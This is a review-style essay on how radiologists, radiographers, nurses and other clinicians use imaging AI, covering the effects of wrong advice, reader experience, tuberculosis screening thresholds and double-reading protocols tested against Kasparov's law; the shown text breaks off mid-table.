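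False alarms had the opposite effect. With the AI, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the women it had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' suggestion that vendors should therefore concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms themselves. Both changes could also have occurred because the readers became more reluctant to recall women in the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women whatever the AI showed them. The AI could still have caused that reluctance.

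Taib and colleagues did not split their readers by experience, but an older analysis by Povyakalo and others, which Roy and colleagues cite, sorted readers by skill. It examined computer-aided detection, the marking software that preceded today's AI. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling disease from health, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. The best readers' sensitivity can fall furthest if they relax when the software marks nothing. Regression to the mean could account for part of this result unless the researchers measured skill and change on separate cases, but the result fits what happened to the British readers.

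Seniority therefore seems to protect against false alarms much better than against misses. Even the evidence that it protects against false alarms comes from only ten very experienced readers, five in Dratsch's experiment, three in Kim's and two in Pesapane's. Gaube's experiment is much larger, but it compares specialists with other doctors rather than seniors with juniors.

### Whether resisting bad advice means resisting good advice

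Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, show a similar pattern. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that earlier studies found in other fields of medicine. The failure rates in the mammogram experiments were far higher, but they count only cases with wrong advice, including ones that the reader would have got wrong alone.

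The experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI, which was helpful on average. A reader who relies on it less will adopt fewer of its mistakes but also fewer of its corrections, and both may come from the same independence of mind.

*Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports an experiment that found a drawback to this independence in endoscopy, where doctors look inside the body with a camera. The experiment concerned Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a correct first decision to a wrong one despite correct advice from the AI. Non-experts were more likely to correct a mistake when the AI's advice was right. At least in this specialty, some experts do behave like Kasparov's difficult professor.

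Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *k* the share of its right answers that the reader keeps, and *s* the share of its wrong answers that the reader corrects. Then

final accuracy = (1 − *e*)*k* + *es*,

which is the earlier override formula written in terms of the reader's habits. Take two invented readers. The deferential reader keeps 99% of the AI's right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. The independent reader keeps only 94% of the right answers but corrects 60% of the wrong ones. The table gives the number of correct answers in 1,000 cases, counting all errors as equally bad:

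| AI's error rate | AI alone | Deferential reader | Independent reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 980 | 974 | 933 |
| 8% | 920 | 927 | 913 |
| 12% | 880 | 895 | 899 |
| 30% | 700 | 753 | 838 |

With these numbers, the independent reader does better than the deferential one when the AI's error rate is above 11%. This threshold is the independent reader's 5-point disadvantage when the AI is right, divided by the sum of that disadvantage and the reader's 40-point advantage when the AI is wrong (5/45). The deferential reader, Kasparov's preferred partner, does best when the AI errs in between about 5% and 11% of cases. Below about 5%, even the deferential reader does more harm than good, so the AI does better alone.

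Readers who judge independently will look better in an experiment where the AI is wrong 30% of the time, while those who defer to the AI will look better if it is almost always right. A hospital would need to know the AI's error rate on its own patients before it could use either result.

However, experts may not face this trade-off. It exists only if the more independent readers are less accurate when the AI is right. In Dratsch's experiment, the very experienced readers were slightly more accurate than the inexperienced ones when the AI was right, and Gaube's radiologists were much more accurate than the other doctors when the advice was right. In both experiments, the more expert group would have been more accurate overall at any AI error rate. The likely reason is that experts can often reach the right answer without help, even when they ignore good advice, while a novice who ignores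 it usually ends up wrong. The endoscopy result shows that this is not guaranteed, but the radiology experiments give no sign that senior experts' resistance to bad advice makes them less accurate when the advice is good.

### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

Wrong advice was very common in all these experiments:

| Experiment | Share of cases with wrong advice | Where the errors came from |
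|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after ten correct cases | Researchers invented them |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 | Human experts wrote them |
| Pesapane and colleagues | At least 30% | Researchers altered an AI's grades |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 of 20 | Commercial software |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | Commercial software |

In practice, wrong advice would do less damage across a whole caseload because it would be less frequent. Among Dratsch's inexperienced readers, accuracy was 60 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong. At that rate, overall accuracy falls by 18 points if 30% of the advice is wrong, but by less than two points if 3% is wrong.

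Each error could have a larger effect in practice, though, because someone who sees the AI make a mistake in every third case has more reason to be suspicious than someone who hasn't caught one for a month. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study of pulmonary embolism rejected far fewer of the AI's positive findings by the second year. In the table of invented readers, *s* is fixed, but a reader's ability to catch mistakes may decline as they become rarer.

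Planted errors may also be cruder than real ones. A researcher can attach a wrong grade to an image that any specialist would find easy, whereas a real AI tends to fail on difficult images, which a person may find difficult for the same reason. On the other hand, real errors recur. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), radiologists who used AI on chest X-rays said that they had learned where it often went wrong and now rechecked those areas more carefully. Planted errors scattered over 40 mammograms have no pattern to learn, so these experiments can't show how well a nurse or a professor would supervise a system after two years of seeing its usual mistakes.

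It can be hard to decide whether an AI's advice is wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 school pupils look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with a deliberately imperfect AI, and scored them against two sets of answers. The AI raised the pupils' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, according to the labels that came with the images. But a panel led by a radiologist judged 23 of the images too uncertain to call, and on the other 27 the gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Whether the pupils seemed to rely on the AI too much also depended on how the researchers treated the uncertain images.

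The same doubt applies to mammograms, because specialists can disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories. When Pesapane and colleagues moved a grade by one category, some specialists might have chosen the new grade themselves. Kim's experiment relied almost entirely on a panel of two senior neuroradiologists, which may have favoured the readers who were also neuroradiologists. The most senior of these readers agreed with the panel on every scan when reading without AI.

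The high share of disease in these test sets (half of the mammograms in Pesapane's study) may also affect how people read the images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a higher proportion of cancers may subconsciously change a radiologist's threshold for calling an image suspicious. A reader who expects cancer in half the images has little reason to dismiss an AI's flag.

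The age of these experiments matters less than it does for most research on AI, because Dratsch's program and Gaube's AI were never real, so newer models have not made them outdated. Radiologists' expectations may have changed, however. A radiologist who has spent 2026 working with much stronger systems might find it harder to reject a confident suggestion than a radiologist who used an unknown program in 2021.

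Finally, none of the mistakes hurt a patient. Radiologists might check the AI more carefully if a mistake would leave a woman's cancer undetected, but they would also have a long list of cases and frequent interruptions. Rosbach and colleagues imitated this pressure by setting time limits on half of their images. The pathologists relied more on the AI when they were short of time. Wrong advice did not overturn their correct estimates more often, but when it did, the new estimates were further from the truth than those made without time limits.

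## Nurses, radiographers and non-specialist doctors using imaging AI

No known study compares how well experienced nurses and senior radiologists read images with the same AI, so nobody has tested Kasparov's literal claim.

Research on non-radiologists covers three jobs: taking the image with AI guidance, interpreting it with the AI's output in view, and acting on the AI's result under a fixed rule. Kasparov's remark is about interpretation. In these studies, the people interpreting images are mostly radiographers and doctors from other specialties, while nurses mainly take the images.

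### Taking images with AI guidance

An ultrasound operator holds a probe against the patient's skin, and a small change of angle can lose the view. The heart is particularly difficult to image because it moves and lies behind the ribs. Guidance software analyses the live picture, shows the operator which way to move the probe, and records a clip once the picture is good enough.

Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, tested such a program with eight nurses who had never used ultrasound. After half a day of training and practice on up to nine patients, each nurse scanned 30 patients at a French or an American hospital. A cardiologist or an experienced sonographer (a specialist in taking ultrasound images) scanned the same 240 patients without the program. Five other cardiologists, who did not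 know who had made each scan, judged whether it was good enough to assess various parts of the heart:

| What the scan had to show | Nurses with AI guidance | Experts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, size of right ventricle, fluid around the heart | 100% | 100% |
| Movement of each part of the left ventricle's wall | 95.4% | 100% |
| Tricuspid valve | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Width of the inferior vena cava, the vein from the lower body | 78.3% | 98.3% |

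The nurses fully matched the experts on the main outcomes (top row). They did worst on the inferior vena cava, where one scan in five was too poor to use.

The program saved some clips automatically, and 99.7% of those were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5% of the clips that nurses had to choose to record themselves. The nurses probably had to do this mostly with patients who were hard to scan, so the comparison is unfair to them. But it suggests that after half a day's training they could seldom get a diagnostic clip when the software could not. DESKi, which makes the program, took part in the research.

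An earlier program did nearly as well in a trial of the same size, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers. Eight nurses new to ultrasound scanned 240 patients. Experts found 98.8% of the scans adequate for judging the left ventricle and any fluid around the heart, and 92.5% adequate for judging the size of the right ventricle. The review stresses that an adequate scan does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, and that the trial did not measure diagnostic accuracy or patient outcomes.

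Guidance also works for other organs. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* describes a multicentre study of lung ultrasound in which health professionals with no ultrasound experience produced scans comparable in quality to experts'. *Artificial intelligence guided imaging as a tool to fill gaps* summarises another study, in which nurses at 11 British hospitals used a phone app to scan the leg veins of 381 patients with suspected blood clots. The nurses uploaded the images, and a specialist made the diagnosis remotely.

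*Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review, notes that most research on guidance software assesses only image quality. Even the randomised trial in *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices* had its 30 operators, ten of them nurses, scan healthy people, so it could not show whether they would have recognised internal bleeding.

In all this work, novices with AI came close to specialists without it. The researchers did not give the specialists the guidance, though it would presumably have helped them little on views they already captured every time. The nurses followed the AI's instructions and had no authority over it. In the heart and leg studies a specialist interpreted the result, so these trials show a nurse, a machine and a specialist working together, whereas Kasparov would have left out the specialist.

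### Interpreting images with AI

The closest thing to a direct test of Kasparov's claim is a study from a hospital in Taiwan. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the same commercial AI to radiologists, trainees and radiographers looking for pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung that can kill within hours. The 18 readers, in six groups of three, read 125 chest X-rays without AI and again a month later with it. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave a percentage for each.

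| Readers | AUC alone | AUC with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.025 |
| Senior radiology residents | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.039 |
| Senior radiographers (over 5 years) | 0.840 | 0.879 | 0.039 |
| Junior radiology residents | 0.777 | 0.864 | 0.087 |
| Doctors in general postgraduate training | 0.711 | 0.832 | 0.121 |
| Junior radiographers (under 1 year) | 0.607 | 0.837 | 0.230 |
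| AI alone | 0.965 | | |

The senior radiographers are the best match for Kasparov's nurse. Using the AI, they scored lower than the radiologists did with or without it. The gap between the two groups when both used the AI was not statistically significant, but three readers per group are far too few to show that the groups were equal.

Every group did worse with the AI than the AI did alone, which supports Kasparov's view that people spoil the work of a strong machine. The radiologists came closest, with an AUC 0.032 below the AI's, while the senior radiographers were 0.086 below and the junior radiographers 0.128 below. The readers had to use a five-step scale while the AI gave percentages, and a coarse scale tends to lower the AUC. That could explain some of the gap between the readers and the AI, but probably not the order of the groups, which all used the same scale.

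Experience mattered much less once the radiographers had AI. Senior radiographers led junior ones by 0.233 without it and by only 0.042 with it. A hospital choosing a radiographer to work with this AI on this one task would gain little by requiring experience.

Inexperience didn't make people deferential either. One X-ray showed a fold of skin that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and some junior radiographers still insisted the lung had collapsed after seeing the AI's output. They challenged the machine, as Kasparov expects the professor to do, but they did so because they couldn't see why they were wrong.

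#### Who rejects good advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) measured this directly in a Canadian and American experiment, though they were mainly interested in how to present advice. For *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, they recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Their 2021 experiment had included wrong advice, but in this one every suggested diagnosis was correct. Participants either agreed with the diagnosis or proposed a different one, so they could be wrong only by rejecting correct advice.

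When the advice carried an AI label and arrows marked the disease on the X-ray, radiologists were right 94.6% of the time and the other doctors 86.8%. Radiologists therefore rejected good advice in about 5% of cases, and the other doctors in about 13%. This is the opposite of what Kasparov predicts. Years of experience made no clear difference within the sample.

The non-specialists almost matched one group of radiologists, who scored 88.0% with advice that had no arrows and supposedly came from a human colleague. The comparison favours the non-specialists, because these radiologists had less help. Everyone received advice, so the experiment can't show how much it helped either group. A high score also doesn't show that anyone could have caught a mistake in the advice. The analysis included only six X-rays.

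#### Emergency physicians

Emergency physicians often have to act on an X-ray before a radiologist has seen it. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, reports a comparison from one emergency department in which nobody had AI help:

| Sensitivity | Chest X-rays | Fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians | 49.2% | 87.5% |
| AI alone | 64.4% | 87.5% |
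| Expert radiologist | 83.9% | 77.1% |

On chest X-rays, a physician who copied the AI would still have been almost 20 percentage points behind the radiologist. Catching up would have meant adding many findings that the AI had missed, which takes skill at reading X-rays. On fractures, the radiologist had no advantage and appeared to do worse than the AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. The value of a specialist therefore depends heavily on the task, and a hospital might reasonably choose different supervisors for wrist fractures and chest X-rays.

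Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared a commercial AI with one emergency physician on the chest X-rays of 920 patients, using CT scans as the reference standard. The physician and the AI made partly different mistakes. Combining their findings raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, as expected if a department counts any finding that either one reports. The physician never saw the AI's output, so the study shows that the two could complement each other, but not that a physician would know which of the AI's findings to accept.

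In *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance*, three residents from outside radiology with emergency experience read 563 chest X-rays from an emergency unit. With AI assistance, they improved on all four conditions tested, including pneumonia and fluid around the lung. Three qualified radiologists' readings of the same X-rays served as the reference standard, so the residents could not outperform them, and the study can't show whether AI closed the gap between the two groups.

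The physician must also decide what to do next. In a nationwide simulation in Turkey, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) studied whether emergency physicians ordered a CT scan after an AI alert (*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*). They concluded that AI redirected CT use but did not reduce it. If that holds in practice, AI changes which patients get a second, more reliable examination, and the physician need not settle every doubt by eye.

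#### Radiographers and a poor AI

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied the supervision of a weak AI in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They showed X-rays of arms and hands to 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students, who first judged each image without AI help. The participants then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its diagnosis with a percentage confidence.

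The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment. Since 12 were normal, a program that called every examination normal would have scored the same. The AI's feedback still improved accuracy, except when the AI was wrong or when students were looking at an abnormal examination. All participants said they trusted the AI less by the end.

The radiographers did lose trust in a bad tool, which is useful in an auditor. But a reader who distrusts a tool in general still doesn't know which of its verdicts to reject, and wrong feedback still didn't help them. No radiologists took part, so the experiment can't show whether specialists would have coped better. Each participant also saw only three examinations, in 2021, which gave them little chance to learn how the AI tends to behave.

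Radiographers who write reports are closer to specialists. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how different forms of AI feedback affect these radiographers' trust and willingness to change a decision, but did not aim to compare them with radiologists. FRACT-AI, a planned study, should be more informative about differences between professions. Its protocol, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis*, describes a test of front-line clinicians from various backgrounds on fractures, which will also measure whether wrong AI advice leads them to make mistakes.

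#### Lung ultrasound

The best results for non-specialists come from interpreting lung ultrasound. According to *Advances in bedside imaging*, an AI tool tested mainly on patients with severe dengue or sepsis raised non-experts' accuracy from 68.1% to 93.4%. Experts without AI averaged 95.0% in *Clinical benefit of AI-assisted lung ultrasound in a resource-limited intensive care unit*, which appears to describe the same project. With AI, the non-experts were therefore nearly as accurate as unaided experts, although the bedside part of that study involved only 14 clinicians and seven patients.

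That study also measured accuracy without AI. Beginners were right 68.7% of the time, intermediate users 72.2% and advanced users 73.4%. Advanced users scored less than five percentage points above beginners, while experts scored more than 20 points above advanced users. The advanced group's average is uncertain (its confidence interval runs from 62% to 88%), but there is little sign here of a useful middle rank between novice and expert.

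### Acting on the AI's result under a fixed rule

Screening for tuberculosis often takes place where no radiologist is available, and there the AI can replace the human reader altogether. A worker takes a chest X-ray and the software gives it a score, usually between 0 and 100. Anyone whose X-ray scores above a threshold has a laboratory test for the bacteria. Nobody on site has to interpret the image or decide whether the AI is right.

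Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. This applies to both screening, which looks for disease in people who have not sought care, and triage, which sorts patients who have come to a clinic. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, and WHO (2025) kept it in a later guideline.

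WHO's experts based this view on three independent evaluations, each covering three commercial programs, according to *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*. They set each program's threshold so that it caught 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, then compared its specificity with that of human readers. Specificity varied widely between places for both the software and the readers, and the two ranges overlapped so much that the experts saw little difference. They added that the comparison might understate the software's advantage, because in many clinics general practitioners read the X-rays, and they are less skilled than the readers in the evaluations.

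Newer studies tend to favour the software. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* tested it on the X-rays of 93,319 patients from small health facilities in the Chinese city of Yichang. It flagged 229 of the 273 confirmed cases, while the radiologists' original reports had identified only 70. In *The performance of computer-aided detection for chest radiography in tuberculosis screening*, which covered 49,919 older people, it found 38 more of the 101 cases than radiologists did. The software may also have raised more false alarms, so these counts don't prove that it reads X-rays better. A local worker who follows the software's results may match or beat an unaided radiologist, but both studies compared the software with radiologists working without it, so they don't show how well a radiologist using it would have done.

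#### The test that follows

The rule is safe for people with false alarms because a second test, which does not use the image, decides who has the disease. In the Ugandan programme described in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, a score above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 led to a request for sputum, which a laboratory tested for the bacteria's genetic material using Xpert. *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a WHO notice republished by the patient group EATG, also says that people who screen positive need such a test before starting treatment.

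TB testing is becoming easier. In March 2026 WHO recommended portable tests that can run on batteries and give a result in under an hour, according to allAfrica's *WHO Recommends New Diagnostic Tools to Help End TB*. Workers can now also swab the tongue of a patient who can't cough up sputum.

Under the tuberculosis rule, people who score below the threshold usually get no confirmatory test, according to the Ugandan study. Nobody catches the cases the software misses, and programmes may not know how many there are. Taib's experienced mammogram readers, by contrast, at least had a chance to notice a cancer that the AI had not flagged.

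#### Who sets the threshold

Someone still has to weigh missed disease against unnecessary tests when setting the AI's threshold, but they do it once for all patients. Min (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describes how a Médecins Sans Frontières programme in Manila chose its threshold. The team started at 25, which sent 35% of people for testing, the same share as the on-site radiologists had sent, though not necessarily the same people. When referrals rose, the team raised the threshold to 28 and later to 32.

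| Threshold | Referred for testing, per 1,000 screened | Confirmed cases, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| 28, after eight months | 326 | 49 |
| 32 | Fewer than 250 | 42 |

The last change avoided at least 11 referrals for every case that the programme no longer found, if the people screened in the two periods were alike. They may not have been, because a campaign that has already found many of a district's cases leaves fewer to find. Still, the people running a programme can debate this trade-off openly and revise their choice when the figures come in, whereas in ordinary assisted reading each reader makes that choice privately, scan by scan.

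In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, Carnimeo reports interviews from the same programme, in which staff said that the software had increased their capacity but that the new division of roles was difficult at first. Managers and staff emphasised that they had to understand the software's limits to set thresholds and make up for its weaknesses. This is a kind of supervision that requires knowledge of the local population and the laboratory's capacity more than skill at reading X-rays, so an experienced tuberculosis nurse could be very good at it.

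### What non-specialists cannot supply

All these studies address a narrow question, such as whether there is air around the lung or whether a patient needs a tuberculosis test. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray also looks for other abnormalities. The AI that Ho and colleagues used detects ten kinds of abnormality, but not broken ribs. The tuberculosis software cannot detect other lung diseases, which WHO lists as a drawback. A person with early lung cancer may therefore get a low score and go home reassured. Patients in triage have some protection, because a clinic should look for other causes of their symptoms when the score is low.

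A tool can also be weak at tasks close to the one a hospital bought it for. In one sample from the systematic review that compared emergency physicians with AI, fracture software detected 60% of dislocations and 25% of joint effusions (build-ups of fluid that may be the only visible sign of a subtle fracture). A doctor who assumes that "no fracture" means "no injury" will miss the injuries that the software does not detect.

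Non-specialists can often deal with a flag they don't understand by ordering another test. *When the Diaphragm Deceives* reports a case from an outlying emergency department, where general practitioners work without a radiologist on site. The AI flagged fluid hidden beneath a patient's lung, and an ultrasound confirmed it. Checking flags this way doesn't help with abnormalities the AI has not flagged.

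The experiments also leave out comparison with earlier scans, which is part of a radiologist's work. In the Taiwanese study, the thoracic radiologist who set the reference standard could consult the patient's other X-rays, CT scans and notes. The 18 readers had only one image per patient and no history. A nurse can easily fetch last year's X-ray, but somebody has to decide whether a shadow has grown or only looks larger because the patient breathed in less deeply. An AI that analyses one image at a time can't make that judgement. The radiologists in the experiment couldn't use this skill, so their lead over the radiographers may be larger in practice.

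The professions differ most in their ability to recognise an unsuitable image. The WHO recommendation covers only X-rays taken from the front or the back, of people aged 15 or over, so someone has to notice when an image falls outside it. A nurse with half a day of ultrasound training relies largely on the software to check whether an image is usable. Radiographers judge image quality as part of their job, and at the Taiwanese hospital they also learn to spot misplaced tubes, which the AI in the experiment was not designed to find. For this part of supervision, an experienced radiographer may be as good a choice as a professor, who sees the image only after the patient has left the room.

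## Experiments on how the reader and the machine exchange opinions

Kasparov complained that the professor would challenge the machine, which "destroys the communication". Communication between a reader and an imaging tool depends on what the AI shows (a flag, a percentage, a marked region or some text), when it shows it, how the reader can respond, and who decides if the two disagree. The reader's response is usually the most limited part. A radiologist can overrule a flag, but most tools can't use the reason, so a challenge has no effect on the tool and matters only if it changes the final report.

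A hospital can change any of the four without hiring anyone. If Kasparov's law is right, these changes can matter more than the reader's skill.

### A test of Kasparov's law on knee scans

*Studying human-AI collaboration protocols* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2021) tested the law in double reading, where two people interpret the same scan separately and a third settles any disagreement. Twelve Italian radiologists looked at 427 knee MRI examinations, said whether each showed a torn ligament or meniscus, and rated their own confidence. The researchers set aside the most and least accurate radiologists. The other ten averaged 80.8% accuracy.

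The researchers observed only those individual readings, and no radiologist saw an AI's answer. The researchers trained two neural networks on other examinations from the same collection, then calculated what would have happened if an AI had replaced the second reader. They used the weaker network, which was 81.7% accurate, and tried eight rules for combining its answers with those of two radiologists. They also split the ten radiologists into a weaker five, who averaged 79.2% alone, and a stronger five, who averaged 82.3%.

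| Rule | Weaker five | Stronger five |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: if the radiologist and the AI disagree, a second radiologist has the casting vote | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| Cautious: the more confident answer stands if the case looks easy and the gap in confidence is wide, otherwise a vote | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Specificity: the AI checks only scans that the radiologist calls abnormal, with a vote if they disagree | 84.6% | 85.3% |
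| Sensitivity: the AI checks only scans that the radiologist calls normal, with a vote if they disagree | 81.6% | 85.2% |
| Presumptuous: the more confident answer stands, with a vote only if confidence is equal | 80.9% | 83.8% |
| OR: the AI decides every scan that the radiologist calls normal | 79.9% | 82.7% |

(The other two rules were weighted votes, which did almost exactly as well as the plain majority.)

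The law held in the sense that the weaker five using a majority vote beat the stronger five using any of the last four rules, by statistically significant margins. But when both groups used the same rule, the stronger five did better under every rule in the table, so a hospital with a good rule still has no reason to prefer the weaker readers.

The better process also used more labour. Going by the paper's efficiency figures, the majority vote took about 1.3 human readings per examination, while the OR rule took exactly one. More labour also went into the comparison for the first half of the law, that a weak human with a machine and a better process beats a strong machine. Majority voting averaged 87.7% across all pairs of radiologists, against 84.5% for the stronger network alone, but it used three opinions rather than one. The most accurate radiologist, whom the researchers had set aside,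 scored 86.2% and would have beaten the stronger network without help.

The weaker readers also may not have been much weaker than the others. If all ten had been equally skilled and had made their mistakes independently, chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, and the actual figure was about 1.8. Some of the difference is probably real, because readers tend to misread the same hard scans, which reduces the variation due to chance. But we can learn little about a nurse and a professor from an experiment on ten board-certified radiologists with nearly equal scores.

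### Why the vote works

The same research group later set out the arithmetic of the majority rule. In Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues' *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), *H* is the accuracy of each human reader and *A* that of the AI, and everyone's mistakes are independent. The team can be right in three ways. The first reader and the AI may both be right, the AI may be right and the second reader side with it, or the first reader may be right and the second agree:

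team accuracy = *HA* + (1 − *H*)*A* × *H* + *H*(1 − *A*) × *H*.

This predicts 89.7% for the weaker five. The 2021 calculation gave a lower figure, 87.0%, because real readers and networks fail on some of the same scans.

The formula also shows that the vote is more accurate than the AI alone when *H*²/(1 − *H*)² is greater than *A*/(1 − *A*). The vote overrules the AI only if two people separately reach the opposite answer, so each can be less accurate than the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, its odds of being right are 9 to 1, and each reader needs odds better than 3 to 1, or more than 75% accuracy. Overlapping mistakes would raise that threshold. A single reader who overruled the same AI at every disagreement would need to be more than 90% accurate. This is a better argument for moderately skilled staff than the one Kasparov gave, though it requires two of them, and both must form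 their own opinion instead of leaving the machine alone.

### The follow-up with a simulated AI

Papale, Lopiano and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in *Validating Kasparov's Law Through Human–AI Collaboration in Clinical Diagnosis*, with 16 radiologists looking for fractures on 18 X-rays. The AI was again simulated, with an accuracy of 89% and confidence that matched how often it was right. Three rules reached an accuracy of 91% to 92%, compared with 82% for a simple majority. The best results were 97% for the stronger half of the radiologists and 92% for the weaker half.

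The researchers concluded that weaker readers under superior rules outperformed stronger readers under inferior ones, and that this validates Kasparov's law. The test is close to circular because they called a rule superior or inferior according to how it had performed with these radiologists, so comparing the best rules with the worst was likely to favour the best. There were also only 18 X-rays, so a single one moves a reader's score by 5.6 points.

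Some of the successful rules also work partly by ignoring the weak human. One of them, again called Presumptuous, relies on confidence only if both parties have passed an accuracy threshold. Otherwise it uses the more accurate party's answer, which will usually be the AI's when a weak radiologist is paired with an AI that is right 89% of the time. The 2021 version relied on confidence alone and was among the worst rules. The ranking of rules evidently depends on their details and on the AI, so a hospital couldn't just adopt the best rule from either experiment.

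*Process over Skill* (Cabitza, 2026), a longer account, appears to describe the same radiologists. It makes a weaker claim for the law, treating it as a way to find situations where process matters more than skill. Proficient radiologists gained little from the rules and sometimes became less accurate.

### Whether the reader or the AI goes first

The experiments so far combined opinions without showing people the AI's answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when people see it. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings, with an AI that their employer was considering using. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record their own answers before seeing the output and could then revise them.

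| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy on all findings (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which readers found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Showing readers the AI's opinion at once made them follow it more, whether it was right or wrong. The resulting gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

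Readers who answered before seeing the AI's answer hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the cases in which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate. The researchers had balanced the two groups for years of experience, so temperament is an unlikely explanation. People find it hard to reconsider a question they have just answered. A professor who seems too proud to listen may only have committed to an answer before the AI's appeared, and a different screen design might prevent that.

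The order also affected how often readers wanted a colleague's opinion after disagreeing with the AI. When readers reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw its output at once wanted a second opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. Readers with more years of experience asked for second opinions less often. This slightly supports Kasparov's view, although Fogliato and colleagues did not show that the experienced readers needed second opinions.

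Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, hounds and white boxes*, found a clearer advantage for showing the AI's opinion first. In their experiments, 12 radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans and 44 readers of varying expertise read 20 electrocardiograms. AI-first protocols were more accurate than human-first protocols, and more accurate than either the humans or the AI alone.

The AI's false marks unsettled residents in Kim and colleagues' brain aneurysm experiment, but the conditions favoured trust in the AI. Kim and colleagues had first shown readers five examples in which the AI was right, and had told them to look at its marks before the scan. The residents might have resisted more of the false marks if they had read the scan first. Concurrent reading also seems to sway juniors more than seniors. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026),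 residents and less experienced readers tended to change their initial scores when they had the AI, but the AI made little difference to how consistent readers were with themselves.

A hospital's choice of whether the doctor or the AI reads first may depend less on accuracy than on training. Xiao preferred that the doctor read first to protect young doctors' skills, and if this works, it is worth losing one point of accuracy.

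### An AI's opinion and a colleague's

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested whether radiologists treat a machine's opinion differently from a colleague's. Four radiologists gave the second and final reading of 220 women's mammograms, with boxes on the images marking what the first reader found suspicious. For each mammogram, the study randomized whether the boxes came from a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader knew which. The AI's maker took part in the research.

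Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The AI's false alarms account for most of this difference, since its specificity when working alone was 71.5%, against 84.5% for the human first readers. Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI as after a colleague. The second readers also corrected more when they knew who had read first (19.1% against 13.6%), and challenging the first reading improved the result in this experiment.

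But they were too ready to dismiss the AI's flags for cancer. They dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and none from a human colleague. In six of the 13 cases they did not know that the flag came from an AI, so prejudice against machines can't be the whole reason. Most of the tumours were small or subtle.

The paper's counts make it possible to judge these overrides by the thresholds that follow from the relative cost of the two kinds of error. Over 1,760 readings of a single breast, including those in which a human had gone first, the second readers made 281 changes:

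| Change by the second reader | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
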